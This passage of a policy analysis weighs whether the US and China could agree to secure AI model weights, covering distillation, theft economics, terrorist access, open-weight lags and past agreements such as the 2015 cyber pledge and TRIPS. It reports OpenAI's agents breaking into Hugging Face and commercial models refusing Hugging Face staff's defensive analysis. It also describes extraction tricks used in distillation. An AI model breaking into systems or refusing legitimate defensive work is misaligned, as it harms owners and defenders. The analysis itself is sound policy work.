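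The two sides disagree more about whether distillation is wrong and how much it contributes than about whether it happens. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, most of them by MiniMax. The number of exchanges shows how much a company took, but the benefit is hard to measure from outside because it depends on which skill the company wants and how well it can use the data. The agencies and Anthropic also have reasons to stress the Americans' contribution, and Beijing has reasons to play it down.

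Both accounts suggest that weight theft is less valuable while distillation remains possible. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers already get much of what they want from American models without the weights. If Beijing is right, they rely mainly on their own research and need little from American models. Which account is right matters much more if distillation stops, because the American one implies that China would lose a great deal and badly want a replacement.

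### If the other routes stay open

The better a laggard's substitutes for theft, the less it gives up by accepting hardening. Suppose, purely for illustration, that theft supplies a tenth of what the laggard learns from the leader, distillation four tenths and everything else the remaining half. By Gan's constant-speed formula, if hardening ended all theft, a laggard seven months behind would fall to 7 / 0.9, or about 7.8 months behind, a loss of less than a month.

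Good substitutes for theft also shorten the lag, which makes each stolen model less useful, and they are safer. A developer caught distilling may lose its accounts, and in July Bessent threatened sanctions, but a government caught inside an American data centre would risk a much more serious crisis.

But the laggard's spies may want the models that are hardest to distill. If a developer withholds its most dangerous model, or sells a version that refuses military requests, a rival can't copy those abilities through distillation. E may be close to zero for an ordinary commercial model but could still be large for a model that can break into well-defended networks. Terrorists would presumably want that kind of model too. Good substitutes for theft therefore reduce the laggard's loss least for the models where an agreement would do the most good.

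### If distillation closes too

The conclusion reverses if the leader also shuts down distillation. In the same example, losing distillation would increase the laggard's lag from seven months to 7 / 0.6, or about 11.7 months. If hardening then ended theft as well, the lag would grow to 14 months. Losing theft now adds 2.3 months to the lag instead of 0.8, about three times as much, even though the amount of spying hasn't changed. A single stolen model also becomes nearly three times as valuable, because its value grows with the square of the lag.

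If theft were three times as valuable in the earlier dollar example, the laggard would be giving up $6 billion a year to avoid $3 billion of harm, so it should refuse.

American companies and officials are already trying to close this route. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. One stops users from altering the history of a conversation, a trick that can help them extract a model's reasoning. VOA reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and had linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Chan expects such defences to affect certain Chinese laboratories fairly soon, because the defences interfere with the post-training of models released between flagships.

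Developers are unlikely to stop distillation completely. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The September advisory suggests that developers could secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but The Next Web points out that honest customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it. Developers could stop most distillation by selling their best models to very few people, but they would lose a lot of revenue.

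Washington is also restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent them large amounts of advanced computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). VOA reports that the next flagship model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), GLM-5.5, is behind schedule.

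Having fewer chips gives a laggard more reason to steal a model, because theft spares it the long pretraining run, but also leaves it less able to run the model. The saved training surely matters more for an intelligence service that needs only a few copies, while the shortage of chips to run the model might matter more for a country that wants to use it across its economy.

American negotiators could therefore make an agreement to secure model weights harder for China to accept if they also asked for an end to distillation. The Straits Times reports that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China would give up less under a deal that covered only model weights, but it would have to trust that Washington wasn't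 about to block distillation as well.

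## How far hardening keeps powerful models from terrorists

Hardening protects a country from terrorists only if they can't get an equally good model another way. In the invented example behind the shared-fear argument, hardening removed 60 percent of the yearly chance of an attack with stolen weights, and the laggard needed a 40 percent reduction to break even. The laggard would therefore lose from the deal if attackers could carry out more than a third of the blocked attacks with an equally good model from another source.

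### The routes to a model

Terrorists' best-documented route to powerful models is an ordinary account. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study from July, which found that militants of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices. Hardening doesn't prevent this, but it does keep terrorists from stealing the weights to escape the refusals and monitoring that come with an account.

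| Route | Does hardening close it? |
|---|---|
| The group breaks in itself | Mostly, from SL3 |
| An insider hands over a copy | Partly, because some staff still need access |
| Criminals steal the weights and sell them | Mostly, from SL3, if every developer reaches it |
| A state steals the weights and then loses them | Only slightly at SL3, much more at SL4 |
| A developer publishes the weights | No |
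| The group pays for an account | No |

Criminals can sell the same file to any number of buyers, so the least secure developer matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 0.2 percent yearly chance of losing one to criminals. The chance that at least one company loses a model is then about 1 percent a year. If four of them cut their chance to 0.02 percent and the fifth does nothing, the combined chance falls only to about 0.28 percent, most of it from the fifth company. This is a reason to prefer a legal requirement to voluntary promises, and to worry about foreign developers.

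### A copy in the laggard's hands

SL3 should stop terrorists but not a determined state. The laggard's spies may therefore steal a copy that terrorists could not have taken from the developer, and terrorists would then only have to get past the laggard's security to steal that copy.

An intelligence service has good reason to guard a stolen model closely, because a leak would waste an expensive operation and might expose the theft. But to benefit from the model, the state has to let hackers, weapons researchers or contractors work with it, and anyone who can reach the files could copy them.

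Suppose the laggard has a 50 percent chance of stealing a copy each year, and a stolen copy has a 1 percent chance of reaching terrorists who then use it in an attack. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If theft directly from the leader adds another 0.5 points, the total is 1 percent, as in the earlier example. The table shows how hardening changes each part. The numbers are again invented, but they keep the earlier assumptions that SL3 stops half of the laggard's thefts and SL4 stops 90 percent.

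| Who hardens | Attack after direct theft | Laggard steals a copy | Stolen copy leads to an attack | Total chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50% | 50% | 1% | 1.00% |
| Leader, to SL3 | 0.30% | 25% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Both, to SL3 | 0.30% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.40% |
| Leader, to SL4 | 0.25% | 5% | 1% | 0.30% |

When the leader is at SL3, the laggard's security lowers the total from 0.55 to 0.40 percent. If an attack would do $500 billion of damage to the leader, that reduction is worth $750 million a year to it, even though the laggard is guarding a model it stole from the leader. So the leader has a reason to care about the laggard's security however good the laggard's own models are.

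The leader could instead move to SL4, which does slightly more good and requires nothing from the laggard. Better security at the laggard would then be worth only about $150 million a year, because the laggard would rarely have a stolen copy to lose. A laggard would much rather promise to guard whatever it holds than lose its chance to steal, and a leader that finds SL4 too slow or too expensive might settle for that promise.

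The two governments would find such a bargain awkward to write down. If Washington asked Beijing to protect stolen American models, it would seem to accept the theft, and Beijing would be admitting to the theft if it agreed. They could avoid the problem by setting a standard for every site that holds the weights of models above some level of capability, wherever the weights came from. The standard would have to apply to military and intelligence sites, which are the most likely places for a stolen copy and the hardest to inspect.

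Terrorists could also benefit without stealing any weights themselves. If a Chinese company trained a model on a stolen model's answers and then published the new model's weights, terrorists could download it and gain some of the stolen model's abilities. Better security at Chinese data centres wouldn't prevent this.

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen model weights, let alone to have lost stolen ones, so the case for worrying about a thief state rests on reasoning. The 1 percent estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. If it is ten times too low, leaks from the laggard become by far the largest part of the danger, and an SL3 agreement that doesn't cover them protects very little.

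### Models anyone can download

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate comes from an index that combines results on many tests. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months, so the gap had not been closing on that measure.

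*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on these attacks, and that model was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests.

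AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has few of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months in hacking and about six months overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October finding that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. The longer lag doesn't necessarily mean the gap is growing again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

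A short lag can also mean a large difference in danger if closed models have just jumped in capability. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57 on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous new ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in June. Hardening keeps that ability from terrorists for five months, until they can download the open-weight model. By June there will be a better closed model to protect, so hardening remains useful, but it only keeps terrorists a few months behind the frontier.

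The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. If a software company fixes the flaws that the closed model can exploit before the open model is released, terrorists can't use the open model to exploit them. If nothing changes in the meantime, terrorists who would have attacked in February can attack in July instead. Publishing a fix can also help attackers until users receive it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

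Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Moonshot recommends running its open-weight Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. Few terrorist groups could buy that many, though they might rent them. A stolen frontier model would need many chips too. Smaller models are much cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

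The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a shorter lag reduces both what the laggard gains from hardening and what it loses. In the running example, hardening spares the laggard $3 billion of expected harm and costs it $2 billion in forgone theft. If the lag halves and protection is proportional to it, the harm avoided falls to $1.5 billion. The value of a theft grows roughly with the square of the lag, so the forgone theft falls to $0.5 billion. The laggard still gains $1 billion before the cost of its own security, but it now gives up much less to the leader. It would refuse only if k, its concern about relative gains, reached 1, up from 0.25 before.

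### Who waits when a model stays closed

Keeping a model closed also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the choice facing a laboratory that already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the system under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, or publish the weights at once, with or without safeguards. While the system is closed, ordinary defenders look for a substitute, as do sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals. Opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait for publication.

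Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of getting an adequate substitute, at a rate λ. The rate adds up all of its routes, including theft, leaks, distillation and foreign releases. The average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate ρ, which gives later years less weight, a group's expected access under restriction is

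A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted years of access, A, increase with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Under restriction, adversaries therefore get more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, A is about 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders.

At the same rates, after a year of restriction, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model would raise both to 100 percent, so defenders would gain more. But it would also raise the chance from zero to 100 percent for a terrorist group with no other route to such a model. Commey's argument against withholding is therefore stronger when the concern is foreign states than when it is poorly resourced terrorists.

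Unlike withholding a model, hardening slows attackers without making defenders wait, because attackers steal weights and defenders generally don't. Suppose theft accounts for 0.30 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 per year. If hardening stopped all theft, their rate would fall to 0.65 and their average wait would rise to 1.54 years, longer than the defenders'. The leader could then keep its model closed without giving sophisticated adversaries the advantage. If theft accounts for less than about a quarter of the adversaries' rate, their average wait remains shorter than the defenders' even with perfect security.

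Commey also compared the policies on overall welfare, which includes the benefits of wide access and the harm from misuse. Controlled access was best in 18.3 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, ranging from 2.5 percent where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2 percent where it was highest. These shares aren't probabilities, and nobody has measured the rates the model depends on. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the assumptions, the overall share for controlled access varied between 7.7 and 32.3 percent.

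Commey assumes that each group gets its substitute independently, but a model stolen by the laggard could leak, raising the chance that terrorists get a copy too. Commey separately considers a state that already has a substitute. Restriction then takes nothing away from that state but still holds back defenders, so only the misuse and lasting harm it prevents elsewhere can justify it. A leak from that state would make restriction less effective against terrorists as well.

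Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one recent case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material looked like hacking. The staff finished the analysis with their own copy of GLM-5.2, working through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commey cautions that the case doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in. The obstacle was the commercial models' refusals, which hardening doesn't change.

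### What a model adds to a terrorist's abilities

Even if hardening keeps a model from terrorists, it prevents an attack only if they needed the model to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful public evidence on this. The experiment, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

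Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The models may have helped people grow cells, since 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, but this difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

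The trial is weak evidence that the models were useless. Its planners had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also novices working in a fully equipped laboratory. A terrorist group would first have to set up a laboratory, but its members might not be novices.

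Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters off. That makes the trial more relevant to stolen weights than a test of the public versions would be, since a thief wouldn't run the filters either.

The trial can't show what later models would do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The trial tested whether scores like that carry over to the laboratory, and for novices using mid-2025 models they mostly didn't. A better model may not help novices much if they fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, but it probably will if they fail because the model gives bad advice.

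*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds support for the second explanation. The mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use, and models from 2026 do better. Better advice doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. But the finding makes it risky to rely on the 2025 trial for reassurance about current models. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

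Models already help novices a great deal with biology work done on computers. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology questions and programming tasks to 10 people without scientific training and 47 with it. Participants who had access to models were roughly four times as accurate as those who did not. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents have since begun to carry out some biological design work by themselves, so users need to understand less of it.

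Experts still disagree about how much danger this adds. Enikos' Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026 quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy as calling the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but he expects that specialised biology models could change this. It also reports that Anthropic had just blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, and that some of the requests seemed to come from state laboratories.

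All this leaves p, the chance of an attack with stolen weights, about as uncertain as before, but it suggests that hardening does the most good in the months when only closed models can help with a serious attack. Before then, terrorists would gain little by stealing the weights, and afterward they could download a model that helps them. For hacking, those months may have come in 2026.

### Whether China will stop publishing its best models

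That period would last longer if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026) that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. He attributes this to fear that Americans could use the models to attack Chinese networks. He cites no law or official statement.

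Chinese companies' actions since then don't suggest that such a rule is in force. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 13 days after MacCarthy's article appeared, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. The chair's statement from that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai endorsed responsible international open-source ecosystems. A rule could still be coming, or could apply only to models more capable than these. Some companies keep models closed by choice. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers.

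The Wire China describes a milder policy, in which Beijing promotes open models but asks developers to check them more carefully. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank with government ties tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. The United States hasn't closed off access to open models either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

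If China stopped releasing the weights of its best models, terrorists would be limited to older Chinese releases and models published by developers elsewhere. Chinese companies would also hold more weights worth stealing, so a Chinese promise to harden security would matter more than it does now. Defenders who rely on those models, as Hugging Face did, would not get the next versions.

American negotiators might therefore want any agreement to limit open releases. But The Wire China reports that Chinese policymakers value open models for modernising industry and reducing the effect of American chip controls, so China would be giving up more than the gains from theft. In the running example, if half of the attacks that hardening blocks happened anyway with downloaded models, China would gain $1.5 billion of protection but give up $2 billion in gains from theft, so it should refuse. With a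 limit on open releases that restored the full $3 billion of protection, China should accept only if publishing its best models was worth less than $1 billion a year to it, before counting the cost of security.

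## Whether laggards have accepted such limits before, and on what terms

States that were behind have accepted limits that favoured the states ahead, so the asymmetry doesn't make agreement impossible. In 2015 China promised to stop hacking foreign companies to steal their secrets, although it had much more to gain from such theft than the United States did. It made the promise under threat of sanctions and soon faced charges of cheating. In 1994, after years of pressure, poorer countries agreed to enforce patents that belonged mostly to companies in richer ones, in exchange for trade.

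### The promise of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced a narrow commitment. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015).

Each of those qualifications narrows the agreement. Bribing an employee isn't theft by computer. A government that pays contractors and asks no questions might claim not to know what they steal. An agency that takes a design for the army, and only later passes it to a manufacturer, could deny that it meant to help the manufacturer. In *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal and Laskai point out that attacks on defence contractors might therefore fall outside the agreement.

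The two presidents also described the commitment differently. In the official White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi renounced online theft of intellectual property, through his interpreter, without mentioning the purpose of the theft. Obama said Xi had told him that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, which Obama said he completely understood.

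Obama said at the same event that his government didn't spy for commercial gain, so by its own account the United States gave up nothing. The pledge formally bound both countries but required only China to change, which made it at least as lopsided as a pledge about weights would be.

China signed mainly to avoid US sanctions. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a memorandum from the US Congress's research service, describes how the pressure grew. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced hacks of 141 firms to a group it linked to the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, the first such charges against state actors. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over hacking, and shortly before Xi's state visit the press reported that he might use it. Some analysts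 thought that sanctions then would make Xi cancel. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, and four days of talks produced the agreement.

For his part, Xi suggested at the news conference that Washington recognise China as a market economy and ease its export controls on civilian technology, but the fact sheet includes neither. It provides for twice-yearly ministerial meetings, a hotline, and timely answers to requests for help with cybercrime investigations. Those arrangements gave each government a way to raise complaints, but neither could inspect the other's hacking units. Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the threat of sanctions.

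### Why the break-ins fell

Chinese break-ins did become much rarer. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 networks that they entered between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them American. More than 70 of these intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), quoted security executives and government advisers who said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

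However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. It attributed the overall decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, his crackdown on officials who used state resources for their own ends, publicity about the hacking, and American pressure. The timing fits the indictments of May 2014 and the reorganisation about equally well, so the data can't show how much the threats achieved, let alone the agreement.

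Some of the decline may also have come from hackers hiding their intrusions better. Segal and Laskai suggest that China was moving its hacking from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers in its Ministry of State Security. FireEye could count only the intrusions that it detected with its own tools or learned of from its customers. China also increased its attacks in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, as it reduced those on American networks.

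For model weights, which break-ins continue matters more than how many stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out. Because such software has both military and commercial uses, FireEye notes that nobody can tell whether the espionage is military or commercial without seeing what the thief does with the data. An AI model is an extreme case of the same problem. Most of East Germany's gain from spying came from a few valuable items. Similarly, a laggard could cut its break-ins by 90 percent and give up very little if it kept the one that reaches a frontier model.

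### The charge of breach

American complaints resumed within about two years. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. In 2018 the Trump administration formally accused Beijing of continuing to take American firms' trade secrets. This accusation went further than experts' earlier view that China's attacks on defence contractors exploited a grey area, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*.

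American officials weren't entirely consistent about whether China was complying with the 2015 agreement. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported in July 2018 that American diplomats were still assessing China's compliance and might seek more talks. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said that attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, replied the next day that the accusations had no factual basis, according to the South China Morning Post.

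Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking resumed. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to get credit for a reorganisation it had already planned. Or it may have abandoned the agreement once the trade war began, because Washington was restricting Chinese investment and imposing tariffs anyway.

If the second explanation is right, the threat that brought China in could also have kept it in, as long as Washington didn't carry it out. Gan's participation condition is that a state does better with a deal than without one. A threat can help meet that condition, as a payment can, because it makes refusing less attractive. In the earlier example of a laggard that would lose $1.7 billion a year by signing, a penalty of that size for refusing would have the same effect as a payment. But a leader that imposes the penalty for some other reason can no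 longer use it as a threat.

China's record on other promises about technology also suggests that violations can be hard to document. Morrison lists eight occasions between 2010 and 2016 on which China promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market. It had already rewritten its investment laws so that they only encouraged such transfers. American trade officials reported that companies still felt pressure but were afraid to complain publicly because Chinese officials might retaliate. Theft of weights would probably be poorly documented too, since AI companies also tell outsiders little about attempts to steal their models.

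In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) recalls the optimism around the 2015 meeting and says he hears less of it today. A pledge not to steal model weights would therefore start with less trust than there was in 2015.

### Poorer countries and patents

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, was part of the 1994 settlement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires members to grant patents lasting at least twenty years in nearly every field of technology. India, among others, had refused to patent medicines so that its own companies could copy them cheaply. Accepting TRIPS meant giving up this legal way of catching up.

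India and Brazil resisted for several years. The United States applied pressure outside the negotiations, and in 1988 it put punitive tariffs on some Brazilian exports because Brazil didn't patent medicines. It also offered trade concessions, but the WTO agreements came as a package, so a country that wanted richer countries to lower their barriers to clothing and farm goods had to accept TRIPS as well.

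Poorer countries also got more time to comply. Developed countries had to comply within a year of the agreement taking effect in 1995, while developing countries had until 2000. Those that had not granted patents on certain products, such as medicines, could wait until 2005 to start. The least developed countries had until 2006, and WTO members have since extended that deadline to 2034.

The concessions made in return also came slowly. Rich countries had ten years to remove their quotas on textiles and clothing, and could keep about half of the trade under quota until the last day, 1 January 2005, which was also India's deadline to start granting patents on medicines.

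Did the imitating countries gain from the protection itself? The economist Elhanan Helpman addressed this in *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights* (1993), before negotiators had finished TRIPS. In his model, a region called the North invents products and a region called the South learns to copy them and makes them more cheaply. If the number of products grows at rate g and the South copies each remaining northern product at rate m, the share of products that only the North makes settles at

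g / (g + m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both rates are 5 percent a year. The North then has half of all products to itself. If stricter patents halve the rate of copying, the North's share rises to two thirds.

The South loses in two ways. First, in the simplest version of the model, northern workers are now spread over more products, so less of each is made and its price rises relative to southern products. If buyers switch between products fairly readily (an elasticity of 3), the rise is about 26 percent. Second, production of the affected goods stays longer in the North, where it costs more.

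Stricter patents might still help the South if they led to more inventions. When Helpman let the rate of invention vary, it rose at first but later fell, because northern companies kept making old products, which left fewer workers for research. He concluded that the South does not gain from stricter patents. Even the North can lose if copying was already slow.

The result depends on how technology spreads. In a 1998 model by the economist Edwin Lai, stricter protection speeds up invention and raises southern wages if northern companies respond by moving production south. Something similar could happen with AI if better security persuaded American developers to run their models in another country's data centres. That is unlikely in China, where American companies don't offer their leading models and the government blocks them, but the arrangement might appeal to a laggard friendly to the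 United States.

Helpman's model supports the view that a laggard needs compensation, but a deal on weights would probably need less of it than TRIPS suggests. Richer countries couldn't protect their inventions in India unless India agreed to enforce their patents, whereas an American company can secure its own servers without China's consent. A deal on weights could also offset some of the laggard's losses by protecting it from a common enemy, a benefit the South doesn't get in Helpman's model.

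Delay doesn't transfer well to AI either. India could postpone its own patent law while everyone else went ahead. In AI, the leader's security is what hurts the laggard, so the leader would have to postpone securing its own weights and leave them open to terrorists in the meantime. With a seven-month lag, even a one-year delay would last longer than the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level.

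### Moscow and the spread of the bomb

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War, yet it helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It particularly feared a West German bomb. It had also learned the risk of helping an ally develop nuclear weapons, since China had become a rival by the time it tested one in 1964. Washington made agreement easier by dropping its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which might have given West Germany some control over nuclear weapons.

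The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest of the three cases in which fear of third parties brought two rivals together. But the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, with the help of stolen American designs, and the treaty didn't require it to give up its nuclear weapons or stop spying on American ones. Only the states without nuclear weapons gave something up, and in return the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. China's position in AI is somewhere between that of the Soviet Union and that of those states. It has capable models of its own, which it might want to keep from terrorists, but it can still learn from better ones.

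| Agreement | Threat | Payment | Delay | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2015 pledge | Sanctions just before a state visit | A successful visit, but no easing of export controls | None | Slight |
| Poorer countries and TRIPS | Tariffs and other trade pressure | Better access for clothing and farm goods | Up to ten years for medicines, and longer for the poorest | None |
| Soviet support for the 1968 treaty | Little | An end to the plan for a NATO nuclear fleet | None | Strong |

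None of these combinations exactly matches a deal on weights. In 2015 the threat produced a quick agreement that was difficult to check. TRIPS has lasted longer, and the WTO can authorise trade penalties against a member that breaks it. The 2015 pledge had no such provision. Three cases are too few to show which kind of incentive works best, but each laggard had a reason to sign other than the limit itself. China could have a similar reason to accept mutual hardening if it fears terrorists enough.

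### Five sets of terms

Proposals for AI agreements range from having each state secure only its own weights to halting frontier development. The table shows what a laggard would have to do under each one and what it would be offered.

| Terms | What the laggard gives up | What it receives | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state secures its own weights, with no no-theft pledge | Some theft, as the leader's security improves, and the cost of its own security | Protection from terrorists | Laws and published standards |
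| The same, with a required level of about SL3 | Easier thefts, though its best spies keep some access | Most of the protection from terrorists | Security measures, if inspectors can enter |
| The same, with benefit sharing | As above, or more if the required level is higher | Money, computing power or access to models as well | Deliveries |
| Open AI research | The secrecy of its own methods | The leader's methods | Published work and large computing sites, but not hidden research |
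| A halt to frontier development | More capable models of its own | An end to the leader's advance | Chips and large training runs |

### Securing one's own weights and promising nothing else

The easiest terms for a laggard to accept are parallel national measures, in which each country secures its own model weights but doesn't pledge not to steal the other's. China wouldn't have to give up a right it values, and Washington wouldn't have to trust a promise it thinks China has broken before. An attempted theft wouldn't break the agreement, so an ordinary spying scandal would be less likely to end it.

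One objection is that such an agreement changes nothing. A state that gains by securing its weights will do so anyway, and one that doesn't can pass a weak law and ignore it. For example, China changed the wording of its investment laws with little effect.

But governments don't always do what would benefit them, especially when companies have to pay. According to Lohn, the American laws on AI developers' security, in California and New York, set only abstract requirements for cyber defences. He recommends specific federal requirements, which could apply only to developers with large revenues or computing budgets. If Congress won't pass them, he suggests that the US cybersecurity agency might be able to order security measures, as another agency already does for pipelines and railways. He also wants Congress to demand proof that developers can protect their technology before giving them public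 money, energy or regulatory relief.

A Chinese promise could help these proposals pass, because American companies often argue that rules will let China overtake them. The effect might be small, since Lohn supports the measures for American reasons and doesn't ask China for anything. As a modest first step, the two governments could exchange the texts of their rules through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026.

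### How much security to require

Negotiators who wanted a specific standard would have to choose between stopping terrorists and stopping states. In the earlier example, a laggard would accept SL3 but narrowly refuse SL4, under which it would lose another $1.6 billion a year in gains from theft. That favours SL3 as the required level.

The agreement would set a minimum, and its main effect would be to ensure that no developer in either country fell below the level of security that keeps out terrorists. An American critic would object that this deliberately leaves American weights exposed to Chinese spies, but American developers could go to SL4 or SL5 whenever they liked. On the same numbers, the United States would have a strong reason to do so, because it would save the $1.6 billion and gain the extra protection.

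No American government could accept a maximum level of security for its most valuable technology, so China would be comparing an agreement that sets SL3 as a minimum with no agreement at all. A Chinese critic would conclude that SL3 is a false promise, since the United States could sign and then shut out Chinese spies anyway, but it could also shut them out without an agreement.

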